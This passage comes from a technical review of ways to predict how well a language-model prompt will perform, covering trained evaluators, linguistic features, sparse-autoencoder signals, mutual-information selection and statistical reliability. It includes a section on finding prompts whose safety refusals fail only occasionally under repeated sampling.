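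For a new question, the evaluator scores every candidate instruction and the model runs only the highest-scoring one. With 110 candidates and GPT-3.5, this cost about $0.0006 per question, compared with about $0.10 for having the model answer with every candidate and then check its own answers.

With several training instructions available, Prompt-OIRL's choices did 8.8% better than always using the instruction with the best average. Adding new candidates contributed only 1.8%, so most of the gain came from choosing among the training instructions. Both methods faced the same questions, so the evaluator could not have produced the gain by recognizing hard questions. It must have matched instructions to questions to some extent.

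Its accuracy figures are less impressive. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, 65.6% of all its predictions and 65.7% of its predictions of success were right, which is what always predicting success would achieve. With Llama 2 7B on the same dataset, its accuracy was 72.6%, but only 30% of its predictions of success were right. Predicting failure in all those cases instead would have raised its accuracy. The evaluator also did worse on instructions it had not seen. For Llama 2 on SVAMP, another arithmetic dataset, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

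### An evaluator that also predicts four quality measures

A more elaborate evaluator, released in November 2025, was designed to judge prompts without running them. Its developers paired questions with instructions to make 11,530 prompts and had Llama 3 8B answer each one ten times. A prompt passed if more than half of the answers were right. They then trained a model based on Llama 3 8B to predict from a prompt's text whether it would pass. They kept a fifth of the prompts for validation, and the model's predictions were right for 83.7% of those.

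The pass mark discards some information, because a prompt that leads to six right answers gets the same label as one that leads to ten. Chance also affects the labels of prompts near the mark. A prompt with a true success rate of 60% would get fewer than six right answers out of ten about 37% of the time.

The developers also trained the evaluator to predict four measures of prompt quality, chosen from eight candidates as the most useful for predicting the label.

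| Measure | What it captures | Needs the correct answer? | Needs repeated answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the correct answer is to the model | Yes | No |
| Stability | How similar in meaning the model's answers are | No | Yes |
| Mutual information | How much the instruction narrows the range of answers | No | Yes, with and without the instruction |
| Query entropy | How varied the answers are without the instruction | No | Yes, without the instruction |

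The last two measure entropy over whole answers instead of next tokens. Let $s_a$ be the share of runs without the instruction that gave answer $a$, and $t_a$ the share with it. Then

$$\text{query entropy}=\sum_a s_a\log\frac{1}{s_a},\qquad \text{mutual information}=\sum_a s_a\log\frac{1}{s_a}-\sum_a t_a\log\frac{1}{t_a}$$

Each sum is an entropy, which is zero when every run gives the same answer. Suppose the model's answers split evenly between two options without an instruction, and nine to one with it. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37.

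Collecting these measures takes many runs. The labels alone required ten answers per prompt, or 115,300 in total. Once trained, the evaluator estimates all four measures from the text, without running the prompt. When the developers removed these estimates from the evaluator, its accuracy fell to 75.5%.

Three of the four measures are poor guides to the best instruction for a given question. Query entropy is the same for every instruction. Mutual information is that constant minus the entropy with the instruction, so it is highest for the instruction that produces the most consistent answers. Stability also increases with consistency. An instruction that led to the same wrong answer ten times would get the highest possible score on both. Only negative log-likelihood depends on which answer is correct.

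### What 83.7% accuracy means

The first comparison is with a predictor that always picks the larger class. Llama 3's accuracy without an added instruction roughly indicates the class sizes. It averaged 57% over the six training datasets, but only 28% on one of them, GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. If the prompts passed at these rates and the datasets contributed equally, always predicting a pass would be right 57% of the time. Predicting failure on GPQA and a pass everywhere else would be right 64% of the time, without comparing any two instructions.

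A predictor that recognized individual questions could do much better. The developers describe splitting the prompts, not the questions, into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Based on the dataset sizes, the pool should contain roughly 7 to 20 prompts per question. If the split was random, then even with seven prompts per question, over 99.9% of the validation prompts would share their question with a training prompt. The evaluator could then learn whether prompts for a given question usually pass.

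Suppose that on half of the questions every prompt has the same label, and on the other half the labels are split two to one. A predictor that always gave each question's more common label would be right 83.3% of the time, almost the same as the evaluator's 83.7%. The true split may be different, but the example shows that an evaluator could reach about this accuracy with no ability to choose between instructions.

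The developers' analysis also suggests that the question is important. Query entropy had the largest weight of the four measures, at 32.7%, and the developers conclude that the question's difficulty and the model's ability largely limit what a prompt can achieve. They also tested Prompt-OIRL's method on the same data, and it was right only 69% of the time even when given the true values of the measures, including one based on the correct answer. A large model that reads the full text may interpret the instructions better, but it can also recognize a question more easily.

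A prompt's text can predict a lot about answer quality even when every question is new. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) took 10,000 varied requests and averaged GPT-4's ratings of four models' answers to each. A predictor based on 55 features, mainly grammatical ones, separated the best-answered quarter of requests from the worst-answered quarter with an AUROC of 0.80. Leaving out the middle half made this task easier, and the requests differed in subject and difficulty. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) trained a linear model on a vector representing the prompt to predict the average score a language model's answers would receive. The predictions are used to choose a model for each request, which doesn't require comparing different wordings of the request.

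There is better evidence that the 2025 evaluator is useful as part of a larger system. Its developers used it to guide a program that rewrites prompts, and tested the program on separate questions with three models. Accuracy rose in 21 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain over all 22 was 5 points. On MedQA, a set of medical questions that the evaluator had not been trained on, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points. Each test set had only about 100 questions, so many of the individual gains could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain such consistent gains by chance alone.

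The gains still don't show that the evaluator can identify the better of two wordings. The program can specify an answer format, add steps for checking the work or clarify the question. These additions could help even if the evaluator ranked prompts badly.

The candidates in the evaluator's training data weren't paraphrases either. They included Prompt-OIRL's six instructions and others that told the model to question its assumptions, compare hypotheses or check a provisional answer. These instructions call for different methods, such as answering immediately or holding a debate between experts. An evaluator could learn that immediate answers often fail on logic puzzles and still be unable to rank five wordings of an instruction to reason step by step.

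### Evaluators tested on a fixed set of questions

In *SPRIG*, Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator to speed up a search for good system prompts. They made 10,000 system prompts by combining up to 30 pieces, such as a role for the model or an instruction to think step by step, and scored them by average performance over a large set of benchmarks. For the evaluator, they trained ModernBERT, a small text model, on 100,000 pairs of prompts to give the better prompt in each pair the higher score. Because every prompt was scored on the same questions, the evaluator couldn't gain anything by recognizing hard questions.

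On new prompts, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.59 across three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. If both quantities follow bell curves, this corresponds to ranking about 71% of pairs correctly. Cao and colleagues' probe, which also learned from pairs, ranked only about 50% correctly.

Zhang and colleagues had several advantages. They trained on far more prompts, and averaging over benchmarks removed much of the chance variation in single answers. Their prompts also differed greatly in content, so the evaluator could learn that certain pieces usually help. During the search, the evaluator discards the half of the candidates with the lowest predicted scores. The researchers then test 100 of the updated candidates on the actual benchmarks and use the results to retrain the evaluator.

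Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, came closer to testing paraphrases. Their models sorted 625 software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program must do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed or security. The prompt defined both classes. The researchers had Qwen3 32B reword each of 100 pairs of definitions 90 times, with instructions to raise, lower or preserve one of 30 linguistic features each time. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

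They ran the resulting 9,000 prompts on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured 124 linguistic features of the definitions. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used these features to predict each prompt's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. The forest explained 42% of the variance in the scores. Its typical error was 0.057, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.075 in the scores, so its predictions were useful but far from exact.

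The way the researchers split the data may have inflated this result. They balanced the types of rewording between the training and test sets but did not keep rewordings of the same original together. With a random split, each test prompt would have about 80 other rewordings of its original in the training data. The forest could then have learned which originals led to good scores instead of how wording affects performance. A linear method, which is less able to recognize rewordings of the same original, explained only 16%, though a real, non-linear effect of wording could also explain the difference. Keeping all rewordings of some originals out of training would distinguish between the two explanations.

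Prompts with many compound nouns, long words and conjunctions tended to score lower. These features often came from dense technical definitions, some of which listed up to 23 items joined by "and". Such definitions may differ from simpler ones in content as well as style. Variety of vocabulary did not predict scores.

Length, sentence count and word length explained almost none of the variance by themselves, which agrees with Leidinger and colleagues' finding that length is an unreliable guide. Rankings of feature importance were similar across the five models, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. The main exception was prompt length, which ranked first for Llama 3 but between 12th and 51st for the others. Cao and colleagues found little agreement between models, but they compared rankings of individual wordings of single queries. Motger and colleagues averaged over 625 items of one narrow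 task, which makes a feature's general effect easier to detect.

### Predicting the form of an answer with SPA

*Predictive Prompt Analysis* (Lee, Kang and Yoo, 2025) introduces SPA (Syntactic Prevalence Analyzer), a tool that predicts how often a model's code will contain a given structure, rather than predicting quality. SPA compares instructions such as "It might be helpful to add an exception handler" and "You need to write an exception handler". (An exception handler is code that deals with errors while a program runs.) SPA uses the model's internal activity, but neither the model nor SPA has to write a solution to any programming problem.

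SPA uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as raising an error in code.

The tool first finds features related to the structure that the user wants. It feeds the model two short texts containing the same simple code, one presented as an example of the structure and the other as a generic example. It keeps the five features whose activity over the code differs most between the two. SPA then combines each instruction with ten programming problems and calculates

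$$P=\sum_{\tau\in F}\sum_{s\in S}f_s^{\tau}$$

where $F$ is the set of five features, $S$ is the set of ten prompts, and $f_s^{\tau}$ is the share of tokens in prompt $s$ on which feature $\tau$ is active. A higher $P$ means that the instruction should produce the structure more often.

Lee and colleagues tested SPA on Gemma 2 2B with exception handlers, comments and print statements. For each structure, they used one set of written instructions and one set of prompts with different numbers of worked examples. They correlated $P$ with how often the structure appeared in the model's answers to 427 problems. At the best of four layers, the correlation averaged 0.918 over the six sets, compared with 0.740 for generating answers to ten problems and counting the structures. SPA took 42 seconds on average, 99.6% less than the 9,892 seconds for the full test. Generating the ten answers per instruction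 took 225 seconds.

Most of the prompt sets behind these correlations contained only four or five prompts, so a correlation had to be very high to be significant. The sets of written instructions also included an empty one. If the empty instruction produced no exception handlers and the other four produced 60, 80, 90 and 100, a measure that only checked whether the prompt mentioned exception handlers would have a correlation of 0.93. A keyword search would be a useful baseline. SPA's highest correlation, 0.994 for print statements, would be hard to achieve with a keyword search unless the written instructions all had nearly the same effect.

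The form of an answer is easier to predict than its quality because the prompt often names the form. When a model reads an instruction to add an exception handler, its features for error handling activate, and it needs the same concept to write the handler. A prompt rarely indicates so directly whether the answer will be right. "Write correct code" may activate features related to correctness, but whether the code works depends on the problem and on what the model knows. Two paraphrases of a request may activate the same relevant features and still lead to different results.

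Lee and colleagues call their target fairly artificial and say users would probably care more about properties like correctness. In early experiments, they found features that represent trying again, which would lead the model to offer several solutions instead of one. SPA might therefore help detect prompts that trigger an unwanted style or format. The method requires a model with open weights and an existing sparse autoencoder, though the researchers report promising early signs that predictions could transfer between similar models.

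## Ranking prompts after a few trial runs

Trained evaluators predict how well a prompt will do without running it. A few trial runs take more compute, but they can reveal problems that the prompt's text does not. Researchers have used small amounts of output to choose instructions without knowing the right answers, to find prompts that rarely fail, and to estimate how often an instruction will succeed. These methods often work well, but mostly for choosing among different instructions or different requests, not among rewordings of a single query.

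### Choosing instructions by mutual information

An early method came from Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. They wrote 20 templates, which are instructions with a slot for the input, for each of eight datasets. They filled each template with 500 inputs and recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, using only the first token of each answer. They then scored each template $\theta$ by the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers:

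$$I_\theta=H\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_\theta(Y\mid x_i)\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(P_\theta(Y\mid x_i)\big)$$

Here $P_\theta(Y\mid x_i)$ is the model's probability distribution over answers to input $x_i$, and $H$ is entropy. A template scores well if the model spreads its answers evenly over the whole dataset, which makes the first term high, and is confident about each input, which makes the second term low.

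Suppose a template for judging film reviews leads the model to give "positive" a probability of 0.9 for half the reviews and 0.1 for the other half. The first term is 0.69 and the second 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.9 for every review, both terms would be 0.33 and the mutual information would be zero. It would also be zero if the model gave both answers a probability of 0.5 for every review. The calculation requires no correct answers, but a model that confidently swapped "positive" and "negative" would get the same score as one that was right.

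With the largest GPT-3 model, the chosen template beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 templates on three. On average, it closed 90% of the accuracy gap between the average template and the best one. Even two inputs per template were enough to choose a template much better than average.

Sorensen and colleagues wanted to find good templates, but their appendix lists the mutual information and accuracy of every template, so we can also check whether low mutual information identifies the worst one. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the template with the lowest mutual information was also the least accurate, at 30.2% compared with 82.0% for the best. On film reviews, the four lowest values belonged to the four worst templates. But on LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word, nine templates had lower mutual information than the worst one. Overall,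 the worst template was among the five lowest on six of the eight datasets, whereas chance would put it there on two. (On two of those six, most templates did little better than guessing, so which one came last was largely luck.)

These templates differ far more than paraphrases do. Some present the task as a quiz, a conversation or Python code, and some include worked examples. The measure does less well on the few pairs that are almost identical. Three pairs of templates for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, differ only in whether they end with "My answer would be" or "I would answer". In one pair, the template that was 2 points more accurate had the higher mutual information. In the other two, accuracy differed by 7 and 8 points, but mutual information was equal in one and slightly higher for the worse template in the other.

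The method also can't rank the wordings of a single query. With only one input, the average distribution in the first term equals the distribution in the second, so the mutual information is zero for every wording.

For a single query, the only remaining signal is the model's confidence. One method in Yang and colleagues' 2023 comparison picks the template that gives the most confident answer to each input. Combining this with a preference for templates that produce a balanced mix of answers gave an average F1 score of 0.645. The best existing method scored 0.597, and always using the best template for each dataset would have scored 0.680. These scores are averages over whole datasets, not results for individual inputs. Yang and colleagues also note that choosing by confidence is likely to fail when a model very confidently gives the same answer to every input.

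Both approaches are easiest to use when the possible answers are known in advance. For open-ended answers, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses a language model to compare the outputs of two instructions on the same input and pick the better one. The method selects which instructions to compare next so that it needs fewer comparisons. It outperformed other label-free methods that used the same number of comparisons.

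### What five clean answers prove

A prompt that does well in a few runs may still fail in later ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026) measured how often this happens on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse risky requests. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered every prompt five times and then another 150 times. An answer counted as a failure if GPT-4o-mini labelled it as harmful or as not properly refusing.

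| | Qwen, 5 answers | Qwen, 150 answers | Gemma, 5 answers | Gemma, 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The overall failure rate barely changed, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If a prompt fails with probability $p$ each time, independently of its other runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ answers is

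$$(1-p)^N$$

A small sample can give a good estimate of the overall failure rate and still miss most of the prompts that can fail. Suppose 1,000 prompts each fail 2% of the time. With five answers per prompt, about 100 of the 5,000 answers will fail, which matches the true rate, but only about 96 of the prompts will have failed at least once. With 150 answers per prompt, the measured rate will still be about 2%, but about 952 prompts will have failed at least once.

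Five clean answers are weak evidence about any one prompt. A prompt with a 10% failure rate produces five clean answers in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 45% failure rate still does so 5% of the time. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen answered cleanly five times, 790 (16.0%) led to at least one failure in the longer run. The researchers call these hidden failures.

Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens less random, does not eliminate failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran a fixed set of prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. The failure rate was 7.6% at a temperature of 1 and 5.5% at 0.

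### Ranking the prompts that look safe

Running every apparently safe prompt another 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which ones to test further. They trained XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Prompt-OIRL also uses, on the results of the five-answer run. The inputs were a vector representing each prompt's meaning and 35 text features, such as length and readability. They grouped the prompts by risk category and scored the prompts in each category with a model trained on the other categories. They also tried simpler rankings, such as by similarity to prompts that had failed in the five-answer run.

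The table shows the share of hidden failures among the top tenth of apparently safe prompts under each ranking.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10% | 10% |
| Longest prompts first | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Average similarity to the five nearest known failures | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| Trained model | 25.4% | 18.7% |

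For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the trained model's top tenth were hidden failures (40.8%), compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts. Ranking by simple similarity found nearly as many, 190. For Gemma, the trained model found 40 and the two similarity rankings found 36 and 39, differences that could easily be due to chance. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be that prompts resembling known failures are more likely to fail.

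The ranking is useful for choosing which prompts to test further, but a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking. A smaller test on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, had too few hidden failures to show whether the method works there.

Errors by the automated judge matter more as the number of answers grows, because one wrongly flagged answer is enough to make a safe prompt count as a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that produced 150 safe answers would have a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. One of the researchers checked 200 answers, agreed with the judge on 80%, and considered about a fifth of the flagged answers acceptable. The judge must wrongly flag safe answers far less than 20% of the time, since 95% of the prompts had no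 flagged answer in Gemma's longer run. Still, some hidden failures may be judging errors, and if those errors cluster around certain subjects, the ranking could partly be predicting them.

The ranking mostly compares prompts that ask for different things, so it does not test choosing among rewordings of one query, although the benchmark does contain some rewordings. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, produced 5 to 10 base requests for each of 314 risk categories, then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that claimed an authority's backing. If every base request has one version of each kind, the benchmark consists of 1,898 base requests, each in three wordings.

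Some of the ranking's success could therefore come from wording. The 35 text features include measures of misspelling and references to authority, which could help a model detect the two kinds of rewording. For Qwen, the top tenth of a ranking based on these features alone contained 24.8% of the hidden failures, almost as many as with the full version. For Gemma, it contained only 11.2%, barely more than chance. Comparing the three versions of each request would show whether the ranking places riskier wordings higher, but Broadwater and Broadwater report results only for the whole pool.

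### Why a few passes certify code but not a prompt

Programmers often trust a piece of code after it passes a few well-chosen tests. In May 2026, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, explained why the same number of passes proves less about a prompt. They treat each test as a coin flip that succeeds with an unknown probability $\theta$. After $a$ passes and $b$ failures, Bayes' rule gives

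$$P(\theta\mid a,b)\propto P(\theta)\,\theta^a(1-\theta)^b$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ describes how common each success rate is before any tests. The rest of the formula is the same for code and prompts, so the same test results can support different conclusions about the two only if their priors differ.

To estimate the priors, the researchers took 70 tasks that either code or a prompt could solve, such as recognizing valid phone numbers. Language models wrote ten pieces of code and ten prompts for each task, and the researchers tested each one on about 100 inputs. Most pieces of code were either always right or always wrong. The prompts' success rates were much more spread out, and many prompts were nearly but not completely reliable.

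As a made-up example, suppose 48% of programs always work, 48% never work and 4% work 80% of the time. If a program passes three trials, there is a 96% chance that it always works, because the passes rule out the programs that never work. Now suppose 20% of prompts always work, 40% work 80% of the time and 40% work half the time. If a prompt passes three trials, there is only a 44% chance that it always works, and a 45% chance that it works 80% of the time. Few of the prompts that work half the time would pass all three trials, but 51% of those that work 80% of the time would.

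In this study, $\theta$ is an instruction's success rate over many inputs, whereas $p$ in the hidden-failure study is the chance that the model fails when it answers the same prompt again.

### Borrowing a prior from similar prompts

A better prior would make a few test results more informative. Zheng and colleagues build one from existing records of how other prompts performed, in a method they call RAP (Retrieved Approximate Prior):

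1. Take a few example tasks with known answers and use text similarity to find related tasks in the records.
2. Find the five recorded prompts whose successes and failures on those related tasks best match the new prompt's.
3. Turn each of the five prompts' results into a distribution over possible success rates, and average the five distributions to form the prior.
4. Run the new prompt on the example tasks and update the prior with the results.

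Suppose one of the recorded prompts solved 19 of 38 related tasks. The method represents this record as a Beta distribution (a standard way to describe an unknown success rate) with a mean of 50%. If the new prompt then passes three tests, the estimate rises to only 53%. If the method had instead started by assuming that all success rates were equally likely, the same three passes would give an estimate of 80%. A relevant record prevents a few lucky passes from raising the estimate too far, but a misleading one could keep the estimate for a good prompt too low. The method therefore gives less weight to records that don't fit the new prompt's test results, and it limits the weight of any single record.

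The method needs more than a few runs in practice. Step 2, as the paper describes it, requires running the new prompt on the related tasks, and the researchers used 100 of them. These tasks already have known answers, so the user saves mainly on labelling new examples rather than on running the model.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 60 combinations of prompt, model and way of running the model, covering exam questions, programming and simulated household tasks. They treated the success rate on 200 further tasks as the true rate. The method predicted this rate better than starting with no records or using all the records indiscriminately, and it did best when the records included tasks from the same field. But tasks with similar text did not always have similar success rates. Chemistry and engineering questions, for example, look alike but had quite different rates.

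The test doesn't show whether the method can rank paraphrases. Of the 60 combinations, 24 were for exam questions. Six subjects, two models and two modes (with and without written reasoning) would produce 24 combinations with only one wording each, so the differences between success rates on these questions probably came from the subject, the model and the use of reasoning.

How much prompts differ from code also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompts' success rates were widely spread, but with the stronger GPT-5-mini, their distribution was closer to that of code. A few passes are therefore stronger evidence about a prompt on GPT-5-mini, and the borrowed prior adds less.

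## What a predictor of worst prompts would need to capture

Studies of pre-execution signals differ in what they predict and which prompts they compare, so their results are hard to compare directly. The table lists the main studies. The evaluator with 83.7% accuracy comes from *Knowing How to Edit* (2025). In the third column, "within" means that a study compared wordings of one query or runs of one task, "pooled" means it compared prompts for different queries, and "averaged" means it scored each instruction over many inputs.

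| Signal and study | What it predicts | Comparison | Result | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Gonen and colleagues) | Instruction's average accuracy | Averaged | Correlations from −0.77 to 0.18 on OPT 175B | Prompt length, weak |
| Perplexity (Leidinger and colleagues) | Instruction's average accuracy | Averaged | Half of 30 correlations positive, half negative | Prompt length, significant in 14 of 30 |
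| Perplexity (Cao and colleagues) | Each wording's score | Within | Positive and negative about equally often | None |
| Min-K% Prob (Cao and colleagues) | Each wording's score | Within | Weak positive, not significant | None |
| Hidden-state probe (Cao and colleagues) | Better of two wordings | Within | About 50% of pairs | Chance, 50% |
| Model's own preference (Cao and colleagues) | Better of two wordings | Within | 50% to 53% of pairs | Chance, 50% |
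| Distance from original (Fu and Barez) | Reward lost by the worst paraphrase | Across queries | Correlation of 0.36 | None |
| Trained text classifier (Razavi and colleagues) | Right or wrong answer | Pooled | Balanced accuracy of 0.66 | Other methods, at most 0.53 |
| Hidden-state probe (*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*) | Whether code passes its tests | Pooled | AUROC of 0.88 | Prompt length, 0.66 |
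| Hidden-state probe (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*) | Success at mathematics or programming | Pooled | AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91 | Words in the question, 0.58 to 0.86 |
| Hidden-state probe (Kazei) | Right or wrong answer | Pooled | 2.4 points above the baseline on Qwen3-1.7B | Best of four text baselines |
| Trained evaluator (*Knowing How to Edit*) | Whether most answers are right | Pooled | 83.7% accuracy | Prompt-OIRL's method, 69% |
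| Trained evaluator (Zhang and colleagues) | System prompt's average score | Averaged | Correlation of 0.59 | None |
| Hidden-state probe (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | Which run of a task fails | Within | AUROC of about 0.51 | Run length, 0.50 |

Only Cao and colleagues tried to predict how one model would score on each wording of a single query, and their four tests of this gave the weakest results. All the strong results come from pooled comparisons or averages over many inputs.

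### Which wording is worse, and for which model

Choosing among wordings requires within-query discrimination, which most published predictors had little reason to learn, because differences between queries explained much of the outcome in their training data. A useful signal must also show which of two wordings is better. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, show why the size of a change in hidden states is not enough. They compared the hidden states that a model holds for two prompts with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. To relate this distance to the model's answer, they used the approximation

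$$\Delta\log p(y)\approx g\cdot\Delta h,\qquad |g\cdot\Delta h|\le\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

where $\Delta h$ is the difference between the hidden states, $y$ is the correct answer, and the gradient $g$ gives the direction in which a change in the hidden state most increases the probability of $y$. The product on the far right is an upper limit on how much the rewording can matter. Liu and Chu found that it correlates strongly with an existing measure of a model's sensitivity to wording.

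The upper limit ignores the angle between $g$ and $\Delta h$, so it is the same whether the new wording helps or hurts. It could also be about 55 times the actual effect, since two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.018. The signed product $g\cdot\Delta h$ would show which wording is better, but calculating it requires the correct answer, so a predictor would have to learn from other queries which directions of change tend to hurt.

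Those directions may differ between models. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effect of a prompt depends on the model. The researchers used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers per prompt from each model. Differences between prompts that all models shared explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and differences specific to a combination of model and prompt explained another 12.1%. For the number of ideas, the shared differences explained only 4.2%. The differences specific to a combination explained 10.8%, more than twice as much, if they account for all the variance the researchers did not attribute to another source.

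The ten prompts were a baseline, five distinct strategies (such as giving the model a creative persona), and four variants with small changes to phrasing, format, order or spelling. A creative persona may well help most models, but the effect of a small rewording probably varies more from model to model. A predictor that uses only the text could capture the effects that models share, but predicting the others would require information about the model.

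### The bottom of the range

A signal can correlate well with quality without helping to find the worst prompt. Suppose that of eleven wordings, one scores 100, nine score 50 and one scores 0. A signal that is high for the best wording and equally low for the other ten has a correlation of 0.74 with the scores, but it can't distinguish the worst wording from the nine ordinary ones.

In Cao and colleagues' data, the best wording of a query tended to be farther from the mean score than the worst. For Llama 2 70B, the best wording was on average 25.7 points above the mean and the worst was 19.8 points below it. For the weakest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, the distances were 21.3 and 10.9 points. Scores can't fall below zero, so models that usually lose to GPT-4 Turbo have more room above their average than below it. On such data, a predictor's correlation with the scores depends mostly on how well it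 spots unusually good wordings. The opposite should hold for a strong model that answers nearly everything correctly, because its few failures are the outliers.

Even without this problem, a modest correlation identifies the worst prompt poorly. Suppose that, across the wordings of a query, the signal and the scores both follow bell curves and have a linear relation with correlation $r$ (statisticians call such quantities jointly normal). The most extreme of eleven independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.586 standard deviations from the mean on average. The wording that the signal flags as worst is therefore extreme in its signal by that amount, but only a share $r$ of this carries over to its score. If the scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

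$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score of flagged wording}]=\mu-1.586\,r\,\sigma,\qquad P(\text{pair ranked correctly})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For example, Llama 2 70B's scores have a mean of 29.18 and a standard deviation of 15.61. If a signal correlated with those scores at $r=0.3$, the wording it flagged as worst would score about 22, while the worst measured wording scored 9.38. The signal would rank about 60% of pairs of wordings correctly and flag the actual worst wording for about 19% of queries, compared with 9% by chance.

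The bell curve fits these scores only roughly. With a perfect signal, the formula gives 4.4 for the worst wording, well below the measured 9.38. We can correct for this by assuming that the flagged wording covers a share $r$ of the measured distance between the average and the worst, which gives the flagged wording a score of about 23.

Cao and colleagues also calculated the lowest score in smaller random sets of wordings, which averaged 21.01 for sets of two and 17.48 for sets of three. Using a signal with a correlation of 0.3 to pick the likely worst of all eleven wordings would thus yield a prompt about as bad as the lower-scoring of two random ones.

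By the same formula, Llama 2 70B's self-assessment, which ranked 53% of pairs correctly, would flag a wording only 2.3 points below the average.

A correlation of 0.3 would be more useful for choosing a good prompt than for finding the worst one. Under the same assumptions, the wording with the most favourable signal would score about 37, or 7 points above average. Choosing at random among the ten wordings that weren't flagged would raise the average by less than 1 point. A predictor can therefore be worth using even if it rarely finds the worst prompt, and researchers should say which use they are testing.

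### Noise in the scores

So far, the calculations treat each wording's measured score as its true quality. In practice, a model may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, and a judge may score the same answer differently. Statisticians call the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences the reliability:

$$R_k=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2/k}$$

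Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between the true average scores of a query's wordings, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between scores for repeated answers to one wording, and $k$ is the number of answers averaged. A signal measured before the answer can't predict the random variation between repeated answers, so its correlation with the measured scores can't exceed $\sqrt{R_k}$. With a reliability of 0.5, a perfect predictor of the true average scores would have a correlation of 0.71 and would appear to rank only 75% of pairs correctly.

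Noise also makes the worst prompt look worse than it is, because the lowest of eleven scores usually combines a poor wording with bad luck. If Llama 2 70B's scores had a reliability of 0.5, the wording that scored 9.38 would average about 19 on fresh answers, and the truly worst wording, often a different one, would average about 15. Cao and colleagues describe generating only one answer per prompt, so their data can't be used to measure this effect.

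Noise would also lower the measured agreement between models. If two models' scores both have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation between their rankings is half the true one. The average correlation of 0.11 between the seven models would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.22. That is still low, but it makes a predictor that works on several models more plausible.

Right-or-wrong outcomes are noisier still. Suppose half the wordings of a query succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40%. The variance between wordings is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25, so one answer per wording has a reliability of 0.04. A perfect predictor of each wording's success rate would have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcomes. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take 96 answers per wording.

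Haase and colleagues collected 100 answers to each prompt, so their results allow a rough estimate of real reliabilities. For comparisons between prompts on a single model, one answer had a reliability of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas, which limits a predictor's correlation to 0.91 and 0.56 respectively. Paraphrases would probably have lower reliabilities, since they differ less than the study's prompts did. Averaging over all the ideas in an answer, a mean of about 48, also removes some of the noise from the originality score.

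Two other studies separate parts of the variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance in scores into a part due to the questions and a part due to random sampling of answers. In Romanou and colleagues' split, the part not due to the questions combines wording and sampling. Finding the worst prompt requires all three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid q]\big)+\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid q,w])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{q,w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid q,w)\big]$$

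The middle term is the only one that a better choice of wording can affect.

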